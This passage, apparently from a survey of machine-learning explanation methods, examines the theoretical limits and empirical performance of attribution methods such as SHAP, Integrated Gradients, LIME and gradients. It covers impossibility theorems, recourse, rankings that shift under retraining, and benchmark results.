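The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting. The first is that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood, meaning that a baseline value has some chance of being more than δ away from xⱼ. A black image meets this condition for any bright pixel, and a sample of other applicants meets it for income unless they all earn about as much as the applicant being explained.

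The other assumption is that the class of possible models contains enough piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments joined at kinks. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, satisfy this assumption.

Under these conditions, Theorem 3.3 states that for every complete and linear method and every rule h,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

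So **no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing**. If a rule has a sensitivity of 0.9, its specificity is at most 0.1, and the class includes models on which it raises a false alarm about nine times in ten.

Since h can be any function of the scores, the theorem also covers whatever people compute from them. Taking absolute values, ranking the features, smoothing a heat map or listing the top two reasons on a refusal notice cannot improve the guarantee.

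### One score, two behaviours

The idea behind the proof fits in one dimension. Take a model with a single feature t, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare

f(t) = |t − 0.5| + 0.5 and g(t) = 1.5 − |t − 0.5|.

The graph of f is a V and the graph of g is an upside-down V. Both functions equal 1 at the baseline and at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 0 in both models. But near the input, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1. Someone who knows only the score and the output at the input cannot tell the two models apart, because both values are the same for f and g.

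A large score is as ambiguous as a score of zero, because changes to the model far from the input can produce any score. Let m(t) = max(0, 0.5 − t). This function is 0 for every t above 0.5 and rises to 0.5 at the baseline, so adding a multiple of it to the model changes the score without changing the model near the input.

| Model | Output at baseline | Output at input | Score | Behaviour near the input |
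|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 0 | Rises |
| g | 1 | 1 | 0 | Falls |
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flat |
| f + 4m | 3 | 1 | −2 | Rises |
| g − 4m | −1 | 1 | 2 | Falls |
| 1 − 4m | −1 | 1 | 2 | Flat |

The general proof does the same for every feature at once. According to Theorem 3.4, for any behaviour near x and any list of scores, the class contains a model with both. One way to build such a model is to start, for each feature j, with a piecewise linear function fⱼ that behaves as desired inside the neighbourhood, then add c times w(t) = max(0, |t − xⱼ| − δ). The function w is zero throughout the neighbourhood and positive outside it. Because the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood, the average of w over the baseline is a positive number A. Adding cw lowers the feature's score by cA, so we can choose c to give any score. The sum of the adjusted functions is a model with the required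 scores.

Theorem 3.3 follows from comparing two models with identical scores, one for which the null hypothesis is true and one for which the alternative is true. The rule h depends only on the scores, so it rejects with the same probability q in both cases. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − q, from the first model, and sensitivity is at most q, from the second, so their sum is at most 1.

The models in this argument have no interactions between features, so all complete and linear methods with the same baseline give the same attributions for them. The theorem would therefore still hold if the dispute between IG and Shapley were settled in favor of either one.

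Conditional SHAP is a partial exception to the theorem. It can credit features that the model ignores, which violates the linearity condition, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether it fails in the same way. But the theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when the features are independent.

### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem has a corollary for each of the two tasks. For recourse, you can't tell from the sign of a score whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Suppose t is an applicant's income on some scale and the output is her predicted risk. Under the model g − 4m, her income gets a score of 2, which suggests that her income counted against her. She might conclude that earning more would hurt her application, but a slightly higher income would lower her predicted risk.

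For spurious features, the size of a score doesn't show whether the model uses the feature near this input. In the table, f has a score of 0 although its output changes with t, and 1 − 4m has a score of 2 although its output is flat. The corollary rules out the kind of inference made by the team that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a trial rule had no effect on survival.

The dummy axiom doesn't justify that inference either, because it doesn't require a feature with a score of zero to be unused.

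### Why the plain gradient can succeed

The gradient at the input is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it distinguishes the two models. It isn't complete, because the outputs at the input and baseline are equal and a complete score would have to be 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient solves the recourse task on small enough neighbourhoods, because a smooth function with a nonzero slope at x keeps rising or keeps falling for some distance on either side. A smaller neighbourhood doesn't help SHAP or IG, because the baseline is then even more likely to lie outside it.

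In the proof, the neighbourhood size δ can depend on the model, but a user has to choose δ without knowing which model she has. For any δ fixed in advance, some smooth function is rising at x and turns downward before x + δ. The gradient's advantage therefore requires some limit on how quickly the slope can change.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out such a limit. They consider a user who knows the model's function class and its output at x, and call an explanation informative if it lets this user rule out some pattern of predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, even if the user also knows a maximum steepness for its slope. They become informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change.

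If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a slope of s must keep its sign for a distance of |s|/β. With a slope of 2 and β = 10, that distance is 0.2.

In another example, Günther and colleagues start with linear models, where the gradient and one output determine the whole function. They then allow tiny wiggles that barely change any prediction. A wiggle can give the gradient at a single point almost any value, so we can no longer use it to infer anything about predictions elsewhere.

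### Completeness and linearity are compatible

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about methods that are both complete and linear, so it would apply to nothing if no such method existed. Their paper includes a proof that SHAP and IG each have both properties. Some later papers wrongly describe the theorem as showing that no method can have both. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two properties "cannot coexist".

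Sarpong and Commey make a similar mistake. They take the theorem to show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and infer that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. The theorem implies nothing about disagreement, because it relies on models for which all complete and linear methods agree and are equally unhelpful.

Others have read it correctly and tried to build methods that it doesn't cover. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents a method designed to avoid completeness and linearity for this reason. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, proves that its method has neither property. This method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change anything it computes, and their sum carries no information about the output.

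A method can fall outside the theorem and still be useless for these tasks. For example, doubling every IG score breaks completeness, but anyone can halve the scores again, so a test based on the doubled scores has the same limit. A new method still needs evidence that its scores predict what the model does.

### How much does the worst case matter?

The theorem is about guarantees, so a rule with no guarantee might still work on most models that people train, since those models might rarely bend the way f and g do. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that without further assumptions about f, a user cannot conclude that she is doing better than guessing. They add that a general preference for simple models doesn't help, because for every model a test gets right there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong. The functions f and g illustrate this, since each has a single kink.

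Other knowledge about the model can help, though. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the user knows that the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. The score is the average slope between 0 and 1, so it differs from the slope at 1 by at most M/2. If M is 1, any score above 0.5 guarantees that the output is rising at the input. This bound doesn't apply to f and g only because their slopes jump at the kink.

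Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute the impossibility theorem to assumptions that are too general. They prove a version of the M/2 bound for any number of features. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, the scores differ from gradient times distance by at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's maximum curvature and L measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model. The bound is weak for an image with thousands of pixels unless M or L is very small.

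For SHAP, Günther and colleagues consider decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits. SHAP is uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, but informative if their depth has a known limit. The first result holds because the SHAP scores at x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other points without changing that average or those outputs.

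Even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, where marginal SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at x exactly, you can learn nothing from the scores about the model's predictions on a finite sample of other cases. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the same negative results hold for any finite number of them.

Even a known limit on complexity may not be enough if the features are correlated. In another result, the two features are always equal, so the data lie on a diagonal line, and the models are constant on each cell of a grid and average zero over the data. Marginal SHAP is uninformative about predictions on that line, because changing the model off the line can produce any SHAP scores.

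These results do not fully answer the worst-case objection, because Günther and colleagues also ask what a user can rule out with certainty. They leave what she could conclude with high probability to future research. They think explanations can still serve as rough guides in debugging or exploratory analysis, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm, but a patient or a refused applicant needs something more reliable.

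### How often is the sign wrong?

Bilodeau and colleagues prove one result about how often the score is wrong, rather than about the worst case. In Proposition 3.10, they show that for a simple class of polynomials, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. Guessing the sign would be wrong half the time, so scores in this class can carry some information, but not much.

The proof takes the mean of the baseline to be zero without listing this as a condition. A small calculation with a different class shows how much the mean can matter. Consider the models at² + bt, where a and b are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. At the input t = 1 the slope is 2a + b. The score is a + b minus the average output over the baseline, which gives the following:

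| Baseline | Score | Models for which the score has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | a + b | 10% |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | b | 35% |
| Mean 1, variance 1 | −a | 85% |

With the last baseline, a user would do much better by reversing every sign. That baseline corresponds to an ordinary case, in which the method compares an applicant of average income with the whole population. The linear part of the model then contributes nothing to her score, which depends only on the curvature.

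The percentages also depend on how common each model in the class is, so no calculation of this kind can show how often SHAP or IG would mislead users of real networks. Measuring that requires experiments, and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on trained networks gave results close to guessing.

### Doesn't every short summary lose information?

A model with ten features can be too complicated for ten scores to determine, so many different models will share any given list of scores, whatever the attribution method. If the theorem showed only this, it would give no reason to distrust completeness or linearity in particular.

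But the user wants the answer to one question, not a reconstruction of the whole model, and a short summary can contain that answer. The gradient is also one number per feature, and many models share the same gradient at x, but those models all rise or fall together in a small enough neighbourhood of x. Models that share a SHAP or IG score may not move in the same direction, even close to x.

Günther and colleagues give another example, the counterfactual explanation, which identifies an altered input that would receive a different decision. An arbitrary input of this kind is uninformative for complicated models, but one guaranteed to be the nearest is informative even for arbitrarily deep trees, because the user then knows that every closer input gets the same decision as hers. They note that practical methods search by rules of thumb and don't provide this guarantee.

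Their results weaken the case for blaming completeness and linearity for the failure in the theorem. Gradients, which are not complete, also fail if the slope can change arbitrarily fast. The axioms seem harmless in themselves, but they don't supply the missing information about the model, and they allow behaviour far from the input to determine the score.

### Were the scores ever meant to answer local questions?

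A defender of SHAP or IG could accept all of this and reply that the theorem tests the scores on the wrong question. The methods explain why the output differs from the baseline output, and for f the two are equal. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?" and argue that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices. On this view, a score of 0 for f is correct, and the mistake is to read it as a claim about small changes.

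This defence works well for models without interactions. With a single baseline, a feature's score is then exactly the amount by which the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline value. The score therefore describes counterfactual model behaviour, though not behaviour near x. When features interact, as the loan applicant's credit history and utilisation did, this equality no longer holds.

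Under this defence, the scores are also unsuitable for many of the uses people wanted them for, because a correct comparison with the baseline can still lead someone to the wrong action. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who reads SHAP scores as a guide to how acting on the highlighted feature would affect a patient. An applicant who wants a loan is more likely to pay off part of a card balance than to adopt the finances of the baseline applicant.

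A closer baseline would make the scores more relevant to such decisions. If the baseline in the one-dimensional example moves from 0 to 0.9, f gets a score of 0.1 and g gets −0.1, both with the correct sign. The theorem no longer applies if the whole baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. But the scores then divide up only the small difference in output between nearly identical inputs. An applicant far from the approval threshold would learn which way her risk moves with each feature, but not what separates her from the people the bank approved.

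## Which other desirable properties cannot be had together?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about completeness combined with linearity. Other researchers have proved similar-sounding conflicts between other properties, but the assumptions differ a good deal, and several of the results do not involve the axioms behind SHAP and IG.

### Completeness and constant scores within a linear region

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function w·x + b within each one. The model responds to small changes in the same way everywhere in a region, so one might want the scores there to depend only on w and b, not on x. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) call this property weak dependence in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The plain gradient has this property because it equals w.

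The usual completeness axiom rules out scores that are constant throughout a region, because their sum would also be constant, while the output changes from point to point unless w is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a conflict with a looser kind of completeness, which requires only that the scores and the input together determine the output. The gradient of 3x₁ + x₂ is complete in this looser sense, since the output can be computed from (3, 1) and the input.

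Their proof compares the number of parameters with the number of scores. With D features, a linear function has D weights and a constant, but an attribution has only D scores. Two different linear functions must therefore have the same scores, so the scores alone can't determine both functions' outputs. This step assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights and the constant, which they don't state. Without this assumption, one score could store two numbers by interleaving their digits. No practical method does this, so the omission matters little. They also note exceptions, such as networks without constants.

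They illustrate the problem with a model that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither feature exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. With a zero baseline, IG gives these scores:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

Near each of the three inputs, x₁ has three times the effect of x₂, yet their ranking reverses. A defender of IG could again reply that the scores cover the whole path from the baseline, and x₂ matters more early on that path.

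Srinivas and Fleuret get both properties by scoring the network's internal constants as well as its inputs. They call these scores "full-gradients". The earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2, the input gets a score of zero and the constant at the front gets the whole output of 1. These scores add up to the output, but telling a refused applicant that a constant inside the network was responsible would explain little. To draw a single heat map, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the constants' scores with those of the pixels, and they acknowledge that the resulting map cannot have both properties.

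### Useful advice and steady advice

An applicant who wants a model to change its decision needs to know how to change her features. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its scores, read as a direction, always point towards a change that she can make and that achieves what she wants. If no such change exists, the scores may be anything. They call a method robust if its scores change continuously with the input, so that nearly identical applicants get similar advice. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

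The model can be as simple as x². Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right works if x is at least −3/4, and moving left works if x is at most 3/4. The score must be negative below −3/4, where only moving left works, and positive above 3/4, where only moving right works. A continuous score must equal zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though both directions would work. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives a score of 2x, so it fails at x = 0.

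A method that always gives useful advice must instead jump somewhere between −3/4 and 3/4. Two applicants on either side of the jump have almost the same record but get opposite advice, though the advice is useful to both. The same happens in two dimensions if a model rejects everyone inside a circle. The shortest way out is straight away from the centre, so two people close to the centre but on opposite sides of it are sent in opposite directions.

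Fokkema and colleagues' main example is a program that accepts a portrait if the squared difference in average brightness between person and background is large enough. This is x² again, with the difference in brightness as x. For one rejected portrait, they found that LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and IG all returned flat maps that were no help, though darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

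In the paper's example for IG, the method fails for a different reason. The model is e^(−x²), a hump centred on 0, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to lower the output. A user who can only move a short distance must go right from x = 2 and left from x = −2, but the score is about −0.98 at both points, so it doesn't show which way to move. With a single feature, every complete method gives this score, so completeness is enough to cause the failure here, though the general theorem doesn't require it.

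Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise for most non-trivial models, since adding one quadratic term to a linear model can be enough. They suggest several ways out:

- Restrict the model so that the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that everything on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves continuously with the applicant.
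- Explain the decision in terms of more abstract features, in which the model is linear.
- Report every direction that works instead of choosing one.

The last seems most promising for lending, because an applicant near the switching point loses nothing by hearing about both options. If a method must give only one direction, they would prioritize recourse over robustness, which also seems right.

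### No linear summary works everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods can all be described as fitting a linear function to the model over altered inputs. The methods differ in how they alter the inputs and how they measure the fit. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input. IG scales the whole input down towards zero. LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model) set groups of features to zero.

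A "no free lunch" theorem states that, unless the model is linear, a linear explanation that fits well over one set of altered inputs fits badly over some other set. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over the whole input space. Every linear function then has an error of at least d at some input, so its worst error is at least d over any set that includes that input.

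For x² between −1 and 1, the best straight line is the constant 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1, so d is 1/2. The tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1, and its error is at most 0.01 between 0.9 and 1. But at −1 its value is −3, while the true value is 1.

This result is weaker than its name suggests, because nobody who asks for a local explanation expects a straight line to match a curve everywhere. Its practical lesson, as with the infidelity measure, is that the choice of alterations largely determines which method scores best. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics, then disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output if the method is good. IG, LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the disturbance set features to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise. IG and LIME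 did well on the same test even though IG guarantees completeness and LIME doesn't.

Han and colleagues recommend deciding which changes to the input matter and then choosing a method that recovers linear models exactly. For 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (2, 5), the gradient is (3, 1), the model's weights. IG with a zero baseline gives (6, 5), which they count as a failure. But completeness requires the scores to add up to 11, the model's output, and anyone who knows the input can recover the weights by dividing each score by the matching input value.

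Worse, methods that only switch features on and off can give zero attribution to a feature even where the output is very sensitive to it. For sin(πx) at x = 1, the output is 0 whether x keeps its value or is set to zero, so KernelSHAP gives x an attribution of 0, although the function is at its steepest there.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the top score

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examined whether Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that for any number of yes-or-no features from four up, there are classifiers in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

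A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that has no unnecessary members, and irrelevant otherwise.

The function in their four-feature example outputs 1 when x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees that output whatever x₄ is, but leaving any of those three free could change it to 1. So the first three features are relevant and x₄ is irrelevant.

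To calculate the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva define the value of a set of known features as the average output when each unknown feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| How many of x₁, x₂, x₃ are known | Average output, x₄ unknown | Average output, x₄ known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x₄ is equally likely to be added after none, one, two or three of the other features, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, so each relevant feature scores about −0.12. The irrelevant feature has the largest score, which is positive even though the output is 0.

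The problem also occurs in models with outputs other than yes or no. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a two-feature model that always outputs 1 when x₁ is 1. At (1, 1), x₁ gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose steepness is limited.

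For four features, Huang and Marques-Silva's general lower bound guarantees only one function, out of 65,536, in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one. They describe the bound as loose, so the true number may be far higher, but the theorem doesn't show that the problem is common among trained models.

The Shapley values in this example can also be defended well, because learning that x₄ is 1 doubles the average output as long as at least one of the other features is unknown. The score of 11/64 is the average effect of learning x₄. It is misleading only if it is read as showing which features guarantee this prediction.

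The critics largely agree with this diagnosis. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the flaws to the value function and proposes replacements, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes them "solely" to the choice of value function. The replacement that Létoffé and colleagues now favour gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ then score 1/3 each and x₄ scores 0. These scores and the SHAP scores both satisfy Shapley's axioms, as do the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other.

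The corrected scores also have drawbacks. They always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't measure how far a feature moved the output, or in which direction. If the output is a number, someone must decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. A sufficient set must also keep the prediction the same for every combination of the other features' values, including combinations that never occur. Checking them all is too slow for complex models, so a tool called nuSHAP checks only a sample of cases.

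Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features chosen by nuSHAP and SHAP. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of irises, 0.37 on census data and 0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the irises. Even a low overlap shows only that the choice of value function matters, because the two tools measure different things.

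### Retraining the model

The conflicts so far arise within a single trained model. Caraker and colleagues ask what happens when somebody trains the model again on correlated features. Their theorem of May 2026 concerns three properties of a ranking of features:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
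- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom, since scores that add up correctly can still tie. "Faithful" is also narrower than usual, requiring only that the ranking agree with the scores, whether or not the scores describe the model accurately.

To prove the impossibility, suppose one training run produces a model that scores income above debt, and another produces one that scores debt above income. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put debt first, which is a contradiction.

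For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The models 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ make identical predictions on every real case. If both features average 1/2, then at the input (1, 1) marginal SHAP gives the scores (0.3, 0.2) for the first model and (0.2, 0.3) for the second.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The central theorem assumes only that training can produce models with opposite rankings. Their estimates of how badly particular kinds of model behave need further assumptions, such as how boosted trees choose their splits.

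To find out how often rankings reverse in practice, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked features by average absolute SHAP value and compared the order of features in pairs with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if more than 10% of its models reversed the more common order of any such pair. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

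A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of features reverses, even when neither feature matters much, and a dataset with many features has many more pairs that could reverse. The randomness came from training each tree on a sample of the rows and columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned the sampling off, every seed gave the same ranking, but training on different rows brought the instability back. They think the true rate is higher than 68%, but they give the survey's statistical power as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

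Correlation alone isn't enough to cause reversals. In data from Lending Club, an American lender, three pairs of features were correlated but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, however, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

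The proposed remedy is to train many models, usually 25 or more, and average their SHAP values. Features that are equally important on average then get roughly equal scores, and a statistical test decides which pairs to report as tied. This makes the ranking stable but no longer complete, since it doesn't order the tied pairs. Some pairs need more models than others. The averaged ranking of the perimeter and area of tumour cells in a breast cancer dataset still reversed about 30% of the time with 25 models, but stopped reversing with 50.

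Averaging also changes what the scores describe. In the example above, the average of the two lists is (0.25, 0.25), a tie that is wrong about both models. It would be a sensible answer for a scientist who wants to know which measurements tend to predict a disease. But a rejected applicant wants to know about the model used to reject her. If that model relies more on x₁, an unstable ranking that shows this is better than a stable one that doesn't. Caraker and colleagues also distinguish between explaining one model and explaining a class of models. For a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

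### Which results are about the axioms?

| Conflict or failure | Where it arises | Role of the standard axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Scores guarantee nothing about behaviour near the input (Bilodeau and colleagues) | One model | Assumes completeness and a weak form of linearity |
| Completeness and weak dependence | One model | Assumes completeness, in a looser sense |
| Recourse and robustness | One model, across nearby inputs | None |
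| A good fit in every neighbourhood | One model | None |
| Shapley scores and logical relevance | One model | Shapley's axioms hold, but they leave the value function open |
| A faithful, stable and full ranking | Many retrained models | None |

Only the first two rows count against completeness. The conflicts marked "None" would remain if we gave up the axioms, because they also apply to methods that nobody has defended with axioms.

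Several of the ways to avoid these conflicts for a single model involve making the model simpler. A linear model avoids the conflict between completeness and weak dependence in its looser form, and one linear summary fits it everywhere. A convex set of accepted inputs allows advice that is both useful and steady. Günther and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a model has useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. If they are right, attribution methods can guarantee the least for models that are too complicated to understand directly, which is where people need them most.

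## Do methods that satisfy the axioms do better when the right answer is known?

The theorems do not establish how well SHAP and IG work on the networks people train in practice. To find out, researchers need cases where they know the right answer without relying on an attribution method. Some learn about the model by running it on altered inputs. Others build the data themselves so that they know which features in it carry information, but a trained model may not use those features.

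### Small changes to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the recourse and spurious-feature tasks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria, and abalone age), and three were sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random seeds, then applied each attribution method to 20 test examples.

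To get the true answer for a feature, they ran the network on 20 copies of the example, moving that feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. The recourse question was whether increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it, and an attribution score above a threshold counted as "yes". The spurious-feature question was whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of the features in a comparison sample, and a score counted as "yes" if its absolute value exceeded a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate, where random guessing gives a diagonal line.

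SHAP and IG did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, although they also failed in many cases. On the images, every method was close to guessing. SHAP and IG are complete and the other three are not, so completeness gave no advantage on these tasks.

Part of the recourse result comes from how the test uses the scores. Suppose a linear model's predicted risk is −2 times income, with the average income set to 0. SHAP gives an applicant with an income of 1 a score of −2, and an applicant with an income of −1 a score of 2. Both scores are correct comparisons with the average applicant. But a higher income would lower the risk of both, so the sign of the score matches the effect of raising income only for the first. If incomes are spread evenly around the average, the sign is no better than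 a random guess, even for a linear model.

Dividing each score by the applicant's distance from the average would give −2 both times. The impossibility theorem covers rules that do this, but the experiment didn't try one. IG generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its average, probably in part because no value lies below the minimum, so for a linear model the sign is always right.

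The same explanation doesn't apply to IG on images, where the zero baseline is black and therefore already the minimum. Another problem there is that most pixels in the handwritten digits are black, so IG gives them a score of zero, as it does the blackbird's pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that all methods did worse on images because the networks trained on tables were simpler, so a gradient described more of their behaviour.

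The right answer in this experiment is a fact about the model, which is what a refused applicant needs. But the experiment tests the effects of small changes, which are also what a gradient measures, so the design suits local methods. The experiment provides good evidence against reading SHAP and IG scores as local advice, but weaker evidence about whether they correctly describe the comparison with a baseline.

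### Features that help without being informative

Haufe and colleagues want a feature to get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated, in the data, with the target (the quantity the model is trained to predict). They call this the "statistical association property" and think most uses of attributions depend on it, including scientific discovery and checking a model against expert knowledge.

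Their simplest counterexample has a target y, an unrelated noise feature x₂, and a second feature x₁ = y − x₂. The best model, x₁ + x₂, recovers y exactly. When y = 1 and x₂ = 3, x₁ is −2. If both features average zero in the data, every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity gives a score of −2 to x₁, which carries all the information about y, and a score of 3 to the noise feature.

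A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor because the model uses it only to remove noise from another feature, as with age in the earlier example of blood pressure and disease. A suppressor's weight can be large. In a noisier version of the example, the best linear model gives the suppressor −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative feature, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features and c is the correlation between them. With the variances in Haufe and colleagues' illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 makes the two weights almost equal in size.

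Conditional SHAP has the same problem. If the noise in x₁ + x₂ is strong, x₁ alone reveals little about y, and x₂ alone reveals nothing. Whichever feature is added second therefore gets nearly all the credit, and each gets about half when SHAP averages over the two orders.

Like the score for age, these scores are true of the model, since raising x₂ while holding x₁ fixed does raise the output, but they are not evidence about the data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using a link between sex and job performance, or using sex to correct some other feature for an irrelevant difference between men and women. An auditor would want to know which, but the score for sex doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

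The example also shows why Haufe and colleagues regard axioms as sanity checks and not as a definition of correctness. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero only for features that the function ignores, and x₁ + x₂ doesn't ignore x₂. Sensitivity goes further in the wrong direction, from their point of view. If the input and the baseline differ only in x₂, the outputs differ, so x₂ must get a nonzero score. The statistical association property requires its score to be zero. **No method can satisfy both requirements for this model.**

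Haufe and colleagues favour methods such as Pattern, which relates a linear model to each feature separately and gives x₂ a score of zero. That score is right for a scientist looking for features linked to a disease, but would be wrong for an applicant asking what the model would do if x₂ were a clerical error. The right score depends on what the scores are for, so a list of axioms alone can't determine it.

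Several groups have built larger benchmarks with planted ground truth of this kind, including brain scans with artificial lesions and a gender-balanced set of texts. One controlled study that Haufe and colleagues describe found that methods mostly highlighted visually striking parts of an image, whether those parts carried information about the target, were irrelevant to it, or had never appeared in training. Suppressors can't easily explain the last case, because the network could not have learned to use something absent from its training data.

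In one well-known success, attribution methods helped researchers discover that a classifier relied on a watermark that gave away the right answer in some images. This shows that the methods can reveal a shortcut, but not how many they miss.

### Noise features in synthetic tables

Benchmark results in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) are more favourable to SHAP. Katakam generated three datasets with 20 features each, only five or six of which affected the label. The label depended on weighted sums of the features in one dataset, on functions such as sin(x₀) + x₁² in another, and mainly on products of features in the third. To get each feature's true score, Katakam multiplied its value by the gradient of the formula behind the correct label and ignored the sign. The table gives the average rank correlation between the true scores and each method's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

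| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| IG | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

SHAP beat IG on all three datasets and beat LIME on two. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, came first on all three. It is a version of gradient times input that keeps only the directions in which the network's gradients are large across the training data.

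The axioms don't predict this order. IG is complete and gradient times input isn't, yet on the nonlinear and interaction datasets their correlations differ by less than 0.005. The gap between SHAP and IG, which are both complete, is much larger. AGOP-IxG isn't complete, because it multiplies the gradient by a matrix built from the training data, and the resulting scores need not add up to the difference in output.

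Katakam also measured the share of the total score that went to features with no effect on the label. For SHAP it was 16% on the linear dataset, 41% on the nonlinear one and 50% on the one with interactions. For IG it was between 25% and 53%, and for AGOP-IxG between 7% and 40%. SHAP and IG seem at first to violate the dummy axiom badly.

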